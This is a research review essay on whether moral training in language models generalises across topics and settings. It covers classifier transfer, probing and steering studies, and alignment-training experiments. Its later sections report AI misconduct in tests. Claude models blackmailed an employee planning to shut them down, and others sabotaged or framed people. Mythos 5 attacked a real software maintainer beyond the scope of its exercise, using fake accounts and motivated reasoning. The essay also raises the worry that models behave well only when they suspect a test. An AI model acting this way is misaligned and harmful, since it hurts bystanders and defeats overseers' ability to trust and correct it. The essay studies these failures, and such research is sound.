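The topics don't seem to require incompatible rules, because classifiers trained on all seven together averaged 73.3 on the six and 73.5 on the seventh. The losses came from learning the topics one after another. If value training for chatbots works similarly, a developer who adds workplace examples at the end could weaken what the model learned from family examples. Mixing the two from the start would be safer. But BERT has only 110 million parameters, and forgetting may be milder in larger models.

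### Which words carry a value?

A classifier can do well on a new topic because it has learned what fairness is or because people use the same words for fairness in both topics. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called SHAP to find out which words matter in the same tweets. SHAP removes words from a text in many combinations and measures how much each word changes the probability of a label. The researchers added up each word's effects over all the tweets on a topic and standardised the totals, so that a word with an average total scores zero.

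| Word | Value | One topic | Another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| fraudulent | Cheating | 22.6 (All Lives Matter) | 16.0 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | Betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | Purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
| embarrassing | Degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

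Some words can also point to different values in different debates. "Looting" counted towards harm in the All Lives Matter tweets and towards cheating in the election tweets.

The first two rows of the table are what we'd expect if the classifiers had learned something general, though they would look the same if "equality" were just a reliable surface cue in both debates. The other rows suggest cues that work in only one debate, but some of these results may be due to chance. The Baltimore data contain only 28 tweets labelled "degradation", so a few of them might account for the score for "embarrassing". Liscio and colleagues chose these words as illustrations and warn that the pattern could change with more data.

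In the All Lives Matter tweets, words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" indicated subversion, while in the Black Lives Matter tweets "encourage" and "defiance" did. The researchers interpret this as the first group treating subversion as bad and the second encouraging it. A classifier can therefore label both groups of tweets correctly even though their writers disagree about whether defying authority is wrong. Even if the ability to recognise values transfers between debates, that doesn't guarantee that a moral verdict would, or should, transfer too.

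The researchers also combined the word scores into a single distance between each pair of topics. The smaller the distance, the better a classifier for one topic did on the other, with a correlation of −0.79. Each classifier had already trained on the other six topics before it trained on its own, so this result is mainly about forgetting, not transfer to a new topic. It suggests that learning a topic lowers performance less on similar topics. With this earlier training, the All Lives Matter classifier reached a macro F1 of 83.7 on Black Lives Matter, compared with 55.4 in the 2022 study, where it had trained on All Lives Matter alone. People's impressions of which topics were similar matched the distances only moderately, with a correlation of 0.4 overall, 0.74 for fairness and about zero for purity.

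### Giving more weight to similar examples

Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target might help. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022) tried this on the same seven topics in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*. One part of their model estimates the probability $w$ that a tweet comes from the target topic. Another part learns the value labels, with the usual training loss $L$ for each tweet multiplied by $w$. When MeToo is the target, an election tweet that reads like one about MeToo therefore counts for more.

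The paper reports improvements of up to 12.1%, but that is a relative figure, averaged over two kinds of model and measured against two baselines at once, one of which trained only on the target topic. With BERT, reweighting alone raised F1 by 1.8 points on average (0.5 to 3.6, depending on the topic). An older kind of network gained more, about 4.5 points on average. Huang and colleagues also labelled 500 new tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, on which reweighting raised BERT's F1 from 0.790 to 0.805. With so few tweets, classifying a handful of them differently could produce that gain.

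In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on other topics worked better than training on the target topic, the reverse of what Liscio and colleagues found. The amount of data probably explains this. Huang and colleagues set aside 80% of each topic's tweets for testing, which would have left at most 20% for training on the target.

Reweighting assumes that people who write alike also share moral values. This assumption may be good enough for naming moral foundations, but it would be riskier for moral verdicts, since All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets share much of their vocabulary but often take opposite sides.

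### From everyday life to politics

*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024) comes closest of these studies to testing the effect of setting. The researchers trained separate classifiers on Reddit comments about everyday life, US politics and French politics, and tested each on the other two topics. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to label the comments without any training examples. The scores are F1, averaged over the labels in proportion to their frequency.

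| Training data | Tested on everyday life | Tested on US politics | Tested on French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| US politics | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| French politics | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| None (GPT-3) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On the five moral foundations, the classifier trained on examples from everyday life did better on political comments than the one trained on the other country's politics in seven of ten comparisons. It was ahead on care, fairness and purity in both countries, and behind on loyalty in both. For recognising fairness in US political comments, examples from everyday life were about as useful as examples from French politics (0.54 and 0.52). Everyday life still looks like the worst source of training examples overall, but most of the classifier's shortfall came from nonmoral comments, which are the majority.

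This is encouraging for transfer between settings, but Bulla and colleagues don't report how well a classifier did on new comments from its own setting, so we can't calculate how much of the possible gain carried over. Scores on the rarer foundations were also low everywhere. The best result for loyalty was 0.33, so some of the ten comparisons are between two classifiers that did badly.

### Does the model need examples at all?

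GPT-3 came close to the trained classifiers without seeing any labelled comments. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) took this further with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted for all five foundations at once. On Reddit comments, this worked much better than prompting for each foundation separately, raising F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Foundations often occur together, and the model seems to use its answer on one to inform the others. Prompting for one foundation while supplying the model's answers on the other four gave a similar improvement.

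They then compared prompting with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 examples from Twitter, Reddit and the news, and tested it on four unfamiliar kinds of text: rules from Social Chemistry 101, similar rules about chatbot replies, arguments from debates, and short scenes written by psychologists. Testing five moral foundations on each kind of text gave 20 comparisons, and prompting alone was best in 12 of them, even with the 30,000-example model included. Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than no fine-tuning, especially on loyalty and sanctity. These tests changed the type of text more than the topic, so they don't replace the seven-topic experiment. On familiar kinds of text, a small fine-tuned classifier still beat prompting.

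Others have found fine-tuning more useful. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared a fine-tuned relative of BERT with several prompted models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on data from Twitter and Reddit. The fine-tuned model was well ahead on data like its training data. It lost much of that lead on unfamiliar data, but still had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4 with a simple prompt on eight of the ten combinations of moral foundation and platform.

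Different labelling rules help explain the disagreement. Skórski and Landowska counted a foundation as present if even one annotator saw it, while Chen and colleagues required at least half of the annotators for their Twitter and Reddit data. A prompted model that labels only the obvious foundations will miss many that a single annotator noticed, while a fine-tuned model can learn to apply labels more readily. The fine-tuned model may also have had a scoring advantage. Its published recall and miss rate should add up to 1 but don't, so its F1 apparently comes from a separately chosen cut-off, an option the prompted models didn't have.

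The newest comparison found nearly equal results. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and added information about hate speech and the words that annotators had found important. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't.

| Unfamiliar text | Fine-tuned model | Chen and colleagues' prompt |
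|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Social Chemistry rules | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Psychologists' scenes | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Fu and Rizoiu suggest that their model did worse on the scenes and the chatbot rules because these deal with abstract norms, whereas most of its training data were concrete opinions from social media and the news. Fine-tuning tends to fit a model to the kind of text it is trained on.

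Prompting changes what a transfer experiment measures. BERT had to learn the five foundations from the labelled tweets, so its score on a seventh topic shows how well that learning transferred. A large model can recognise loyalty or fairness before any fine-tuning, and its training data may even include some of the test sets, which were public. Fine-tuning probably mostly teaches it the thresholds that a particular group of annotators used, such as how strong a hint of loyalty must be to count. Those thresholds may be wrong for the next dataset, which would explain why a few hundred examples can do more harm than good. The main danger of teaching a chatbot values through office stories may therefore be that the stories narrow its existing understanding of family life.

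## Do models represent right and wrong in the same way across settings?

Whether training on office stories changes how a model judges families may depend on how the model represents wrongdoing internally. If it uses the same representation in both settings, office examples that change this representation should also affect its judgments about families. If it uses separate representations, the one for families might hardly change. Researchers have begun to look for such representations, but so far they have made comparisons across datasets, topics and moral themes, not between family and work.

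### Activations, probes and steering

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each list has 3,584 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to test what information they carry. To build one for verdicts, a researcher runs the model on many judged cases, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

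$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for acts labelled wrong and close to 0 for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. The weights define a *direction* in the space, and the further a case lies along it, the more likely the probe is to classify it as wrong. Researchers can also get a direction without a probe, by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another.

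A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests this by adding the direction to the activations while the model processes a prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, with negative values pushing the opposite way. If the model's answers shift as expected, and a random push of the same size has much less effect, the direction probably influences the answers. Researchers have steered many properties this way, including how sensitive a model's moral judgments are to context (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*).

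In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues reported that language models have a "moral direction", an internal arrangement of moral judgments that resembles people's sense of right and wrong. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each moral foundation. These directions distinguish kinds of moral concern rather than right from wrong. The researchers took them from short scenarios and tested them on labelled Reddit posts, choosing the best layer for each direction. In all seven models that had not been fine-tuned, all five directions separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes only modestly. Fine-tuning strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, the care direction became much clearer in one Llama model, while all five became less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the view that value training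 mostly adjusts what a model has already learned.

### Shared meaning or shared wording?

If a probe trained on office cases also predicts the verdicts on family cases, the model may represent wrongness similarly in both settings. But the probe may instead be detecting wording, because activations also carry information about the words in the text. This could happen if wrong acts tend to contain "secretly" in both collections, or if the researcher puts every case into the same template.

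*Rift* (2026) describes a probe that detects lies in a small Qwen model. Whichever of three subjects the probe was trained on (geography, science or history), it perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. But the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The paper acknowledges this and suggests a stricter test that would vary the form of the deception.

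Failed transfer is also ambiguous. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a verdict probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS and tested it on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe trained on deontology classified 67% of the virtue examples correctly, while the one trained on commonsense morality classified only 51% of the justice examples correctly, which is about chance. The probes' confidence stayed high even when their accuracy was low.

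Xu and colleagues take this uneven pattern as evidence that models don't rely on a single good-or-bad dimension. But the labels mean different things in different parts of ETHICS, so a probe could fail to transfer between them even if the model had one general representation of wrongdoing.

Follow-up checks also weaken the case. The probes' predictions on reworded test scenarios with the same meaning correlated only weakly with their predictions on the originals. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes had apparently learned a good deal about the format of the test.

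### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used a more careful design to try to separate how a moral question is framed from what its answer is. Shi drew scenarios from Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and two parts of ETHICS, and sorted the examples by framing and by correct verdict. The question asked whether an act was acceptable given either a rule or the act's effects, and the correct verdict was either acceptable or unacceptable. Each of the four combinations had 180 training examples.

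In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi found one direction that correlated at 0.90 with reasoning style and only 0.03 with the verdict, and another that correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with style. Two other models, from Meta and Mistral, gave similar results. These correlations were measured on the training examples, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. With 720 examples and 3,584 numbers for each, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, and because the design is balanced, a probe that fits one set is unlikely to correlate much with the other.

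Both probes correctly classified all 240 new examples from the same sources. The verdict probe's perfect score is suspicious because the model's own answers were right only 61.3% of the time. The model might represent the correct verdict and fail to use it, or the probe may have learned wording that correlates with the labels. Shi tested the style probe for this second possibility with a classifier that used only word counts, and it was also right every time. Shi doesn't report the same test for the verdict probe.

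To test whether the style probe transfers across sources, Shi trained it on all but one source and tested it on 60 examples from the remaining source.

| Source left out of training | Accuracy of the style probe |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.000 |
| Moral Stories | 0.900 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | 1.000 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 0.517 |

These scores measure how well a question's framing can be recognised, so they can't show whether a representation of right and wrong transfers. The failure on deontology also suggests that wording contributed to the other three scores. In those three sources, a rule-based question typically begins by stating the rule, while a consequence-based one begins with "Considering". In the deontology examples, both kinds begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and differ only at the end. One asks whether the excuse justifies setting a moral rule aside,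 and the other whether the circumstances make the act acceptable despite a general prohibition. Both mention a rule, so even a careful reader might struggle to tell which is about consequences.

Shi notes that the direction learned without the deontology examples was still close to the one learned from all the sources, with a cosine similarity of 0.835 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). But the two probes shared most of their training data, so we would expect similar directions whether or not either probe had captured reasoning style.

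A harder test used 32 newly written items with unfamiliar phrasing. The style probe scored 0.594, or 19 correct. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and at least 19 right about 19% of the time. A simple keyword detector scored 0.750, or 24 correct. Half of the items were about law, but Shi doesn't give separate scores for them. Shi also set aside 220 items from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, to test transfer to law, but didn't use them in the published results.

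Steering Qwen along the style direction changed its answers about 2.3 times as much as steering it in random directions, which is some evidence that the direction affects the answers. But the published figures are inconsistent about which way the answers move. For acceptable acts in questions about rules, one table shows steering making Qwen more likely to approve, and another shows it making Qwen less likely to, apparently at the same layer and strength. A neutral prompt's position along the direction also didn't predict which style of reasoning the model used. The direction may therefore reflect how someone asks a question more than how the model reasons about it.

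### A direction taken from someone's past conduct

Another way to control for wording is to keep the decision fixed and change only what the model reads beforehand. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked models to act as a person such as Alex. Each prompt mentions one thing that person did last week and then describes an unrelated decision, such as whether to return all, half or none of an accidental €30 credit. The past acts come from Social Chemistry 101, whose crowd workers had labelled them good, neutral or bad.

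La Cava and Tagarelli calculated the direction in three steps:

1. Run the model on the same decision twice, once after a good past act and once after a neutral one.
2. Subtract the activations for the neutral version from those for the good version.
3. Average the differences over 180 combinations of past acts and decisions.

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{good}} - h_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

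The shared template and decision largely cancel out in the subtraction. The past acts still differ in wording and in how pleasant they are, so the researchers also calculated a direction from pleasant events with no moral content. They then steered eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on prompts with a neutral past act. Adding the moral direction raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. The moral direction had a larger effect than the pleasant one in 14 of 16 comparisons.

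The decisions covered four moral themes: helping others, fairness, honesty about property, and taking on a fair share of work. La Cava and Tagarelli calculated the direction from three themes and used it to steer decisions in the fourth, repeating this for each theme. When they pooled the results, steering still worked both ways in seven of the eight models.

This result is encouraging, but leaving out a theme may change the direction very little. The direction comes from comparing good and neutral past acts, while the themes belong to the decisions. In the two Gemma models, the researchers measured activations at the end of the past act, before the model had processed the decision, so leaving out a theme could change only which past acts were averaged. They also kept the layer that had worked best with all four themes included.

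Their second transfer test applied the same directions to 200 items from Moral Stories. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of the moral action.

| Model | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +5.0 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | −6.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.7 | −2.1 |
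| Ministral 8B | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.5 | −2.1 |

Steering worked in both directions in five models, although the effect in Llama 3.2 3B was tiny. In OLMo 2 1B, it moved the choices the wrong way. If we measure log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, steering also worked in both directions in Qwen, which brings the total to six. Log odds can change a lot while a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves.

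Moral Stories is also less independent of the past acts than it seems, since both draw on Social Chemistry. Each prompt in this test stated the relevant rule, for instance that cheating on a school exam is bad, so the models only had to decide whether to choose the right action, not work out which action was right.

Both papers describe their results as generalising across "domains", which is misleading here because the word doesn't refer to everyday settings. Shi uses it for datasets, and La Cava and Tagarelli use it for both moral themes and datasets. Neither study trained on family cases and tested on workplace cases.

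### Can a probe transfer if the directions differ?

The direction a probe learns may carry over to a new kind of text even if the probe itself seems to fail. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations to distinguish single sentences with moral content from neutral ones. On short dilemmas, the directions ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs, but with the original cut-offs, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. The scores had shifted as a whole on the dilemmas, so cut-offs set on single sentences no longer fit.

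A verdict probe could fail in the same way. After training on office cases, it might rank family cases correctly from least to most wrong but put nearly all of them on the same side of the line between right and wrong. A researcher who reported only its accuracy would conclude that nothing had transferred.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared his directions with directions from a separate set of scenarios written by psychologists. The cosine similarities were low, from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. The second set had only five scenarios per foundation, and such a small sample makes a direction noisy, which lowers the similarity. Even without noise, though, a low similarity doesn't rule out a shared representation. Imagine that two probes have the weights

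$$w_{\text{family}} = s + f, \qquad w_{\text{office}} = s + o$$

where $s$ is a shared part, and $f$ and $o$ are parts specific to each setting. If the three are perpendicular and $f$ and $o$ have the same length, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_{\text{family}}, w_{\text{office}}) = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |f|^2}$$

When $f$ is twice as long as $s$, this is only 0.2. The office probe can still separate right from wrong acts in families well if those acts differ along $s$ and $o$ adds little noise.

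Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Advising or Convincing?*, the study that comes closest to varying the setting. They used 220 contested questions from five areas: public policy, moral dilemmas, everyday etiquette, software engineering, and how far to trust AI. They made three open models, with 14 to 30 billion parameters, choose a side on each question. They then presented each question with a user leaning one way or the other, and trained probes to detect whether the user's side matched the model's.

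A probe trained on one area also worked on the others, although the directions differed between areas. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models share a judgment across areas but don't rely on one direction for it everywhere. Their design guards against the wording problem better than most. Each question appears with both sides, so a probe can't infer the answer from the topic. It could still infer the answer from how the two sides are worded, for example if a model nearly always prefers the more cautious one.

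Steering against the model's own side also changed its replies in all five areas, so the signal appears to affect what the models write. But a model can agree with someone without judging an act right or wrong, for example about which programming tool to choose. The areas also differ in both the part of life and the type of question, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the setting.

No probe study seems to have compared family and workplace settings yet. A researcher could write each conflict in a family version and a workplace version, keep the pairs for which people give the same verdict on both, and train a probe to predict the verdict from the model's activations on the family versions. The researcher could then test the probe on workplace versions of new conflicts in new wording, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on workplace cases and a classifier that uses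 only the words.

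## Does training on advice conversations change how a model acts?

Developers increasingly use models as agents that read email, run code and change files with little supervision. An agent has to judge right from wrong and act on that judgment, even when wrongdoing would help it finish its task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations can teach a model to do this. They trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude on chats in which people ask for advice, then observed how the models behaved as agents.

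Each test is a fictional situation in which the model has a goal, some tools and an opportunity to reach the goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

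### Why did Claude blackmail people?

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to teach good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded wrongdoing, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the good-behaviour training might have failed to cover some situations. They settled mainly on the third. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its examples of good behaviour were chats in which the model used no tools.

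They hypothesize that a model without relevant examples falls back on what it learned in its first round of training, which included plenty of science fiction about rogue AI. This fits well with a result from the sabotage test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so it seems to have been a surface cue for whether Claude's usual standards applied.

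The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. In a separate experiment, misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, which suggests this training wasn't rewarding it. But the experiment included only tasks that target harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training for other skills, such as coding, causes misbehaviour as a side effect.

### From right actions to good advice

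The researchers first tried training Claude on cases much like the tests. They had Claude invent tens of thousands of scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical shortcut, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the shortcut. Training on these reduced the rate of wrongdoing only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Claude's normal training worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave.

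They then added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) when generating Claude's replies. The instruction that worked best was to think carefully about the role of AI, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training but kept the replies it had produced. These replies discussed ethical obligations instead of only avoiding the shortcut, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Enlarging the dataset from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

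The most efficient dataset contained no such tests. In its conversations, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let computers take bigger defensive measures without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a limit. It suggests ways to speed up approvals and recommends that operations staff, managers and perhaps regulators make the decision.

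To finish each example, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote the reply to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a long document about how Claude should think and behave. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice brought the rate to about 1%. (The introduction puts it at zero, but the detailed results don't support that.)

| Training data | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with right actions | 15% |
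| Cases like the tests, with right actions and ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the replies | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better than the others on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. The wider coverage matters because a model can learn to avoid blackmail without improving in other ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways too.

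### What made the advice work?

In the advice data, Claude was chatting instead of working with tools, the user faced the dilemma instead of Claude, and the replies were unusually good. The last row of the table helps separate the effects of these changes. Without the final rewriting, training on the advice data lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%, so moving from acting to advising does little by itself.

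Closeness to the test may even have helped. Claude had produced the unrewritten advice under an instruction to follow the constitution. Training on replies it produced in a similar way for cases like the tests lowered the rate to about 3%, compared with 19% for the unrewritten advice. The comparison is rough, because the instructions differed and the test-like dataset was about ten times as large. Kutasov and colleagues don't report rewriting the test-like replies to the same standard as the advice. With that rewriting, 3 million tokens of test-like cases might have worked just as well as the rewritten advice.

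It is also unclear what the rewriting added. Kutasov and colleagues think that the explanations in Claude's visible replies teach ethical reasoning instead of just correct answers. (They had turned off the separate reasoning Claude can do before it replies.) But the rewriting may also have changed what Claude recommended. To generate the conversations, the researchers first described the problem they wanted to fix, a model willing to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles. In the power-grid example, Claude defends human control over automated systems. A model needs the same attitude to pass the blackmail test, in which humans decide to shut it down.

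The lesson may therefore have transferred because the advice and the tests raise the same moral problem. Training a model on equally careful advice about something unrelated, such as two sisters quarrelling over a funeral, would help to show whether good reasoning is enough to change how it acts. If that training also reduced blackmail, the case for a general effect would be much stronger.

The training conversations and the blackmail test may both be set largely at work. Besides the power grid, the published examples include a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the blackmail test takes place in a company. The study is good evidence that lessons can carry over from advising to acting, but it doesn't test whether they carry over from home to work.

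### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts in which nobody asks for advice, including invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories about AI characters who behave well. They started from a model that had finished only its first round of training, and added a small set of ordinary chats after the documents and stories. The model blackmailed in 65% of runs without the documents and stories, and in 19% with them. These figures are for the blackmail test alone and a less fully trained model, so they can't be compared directly with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

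Many of the stories described difficult but ordinary conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. The narrators explained how the AI characters reached their decisions, set boundaries and stayed calm. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced wrongdoing by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

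The improvement from the documents persisted when the researchers trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. However, the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests they hadn't fully learned the lesson. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

The constitution covers many values together, so these results can't show which of them mattered. Experiments that train one value at a time might show the effect of each.

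### Tools that nobody uses

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train for harmlessness on chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into helping. They left the users' messages alone but added descriptions of tools that were no help with the request, and made the system prompts more varied and complex. These changes had nothing to do with the right answer, but wrongdoing on the agent tests fell faster during training. The paper calls the effect small but significant in its results section and substantial in its introduction. Because the system prompts changed along with the tools, the tools alone may not explain the effect.

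The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* explains why this might work by comparing it to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. A network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two, and a wooden fork seen from below in strange light would be even harder. The essay suggests adding unusual forks to the training data so that the network learns where the category ends. It also suggests varying the lighting and surface patterns so that the network learns to ignore them. It cites a 2016 experiment in which varying the wall colours, lighting and furniture in a simulation greatly helped a flying robot operate in real rooms.

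For value examples, the essay recommends adding high-stakes decisions that a chatbot rarely faces, and varying the context, length and incidental details around each decision. It calls the analogy loose and cites no experiments that test the idea directly on alignment, though the unused tools come close to such a test.

The setting of a value example can change the verdict, whereas lighting never changes whether something is a fork. If developers vary the setting but keep the label the same, they teach the model that the setting doesn't matter. That is right for a detail like an unused tool, but it could be wrong when the thief is the narrator's brother instead of a colleague.

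### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A model's advice and actions don't always match, and it can recognise an attack as harmful but still carry it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an example in 2026. In July, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions in nine of 43 runs went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

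In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the attack.

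With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked, or prepared to, as often as before. With all 16 additions, it did so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

This comparison separates judging from acting better than the advice experiment does, because the facts and the target stay the same and only what the model has to do next changes. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough detail about that training to check.

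Their other explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer wasn't real.

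Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had used their methods on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, so it probably had similar training. That doesn't make their results wrong, because blackmail is obviously out of place in an office, whereas attacking is the job in a hacking exercise and the model has to recognize that one particular target is off limits. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they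 don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes a similar gap in three kinds of model, which sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. The models' activations still carried information about safety during the choice, so the gap wasn't simply due to losing that information. Steering that strongly changed a model's judgment had only a weak effect on its choice of action. So even if a model represents wrongdoing the same way in home and work settings, it may not act on that representation.

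Several studies support the view that ordinary chat training leaves a gap between what models say and what they do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words while using a tool to carry it out. It also cites an earlier study in which training a model only on words had little effect on its deeds, and vice versa. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), some models that followed the rules perfectly in text became much riskier once they had tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agent tasks.

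### Has the model learned to recognise tests?

The advice data may have succeeded for another reason. Training on thousands of conversations about ethical dilemmas may make a model more likely to treat a dramatic dilemma as a test, and so to behave well only when a situation looks like one.

Kutasov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models had read about the blackmail scenario in their first round of training, which ended before Anthropic published it. The models might still have inferred that it was probably a test, because the man about to shut them down had left evidence of an affair in the company's email. In a sample of reasoning published with the study, the model trained on advice considers five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of privacy and a misuse of threats, and doesn't mention a test. But this is a single example, and a model may infer that it is being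 tested without writing that down.

AISI's results show how hard this question is to settle. In a larger set of 100 simulated hacking exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests.

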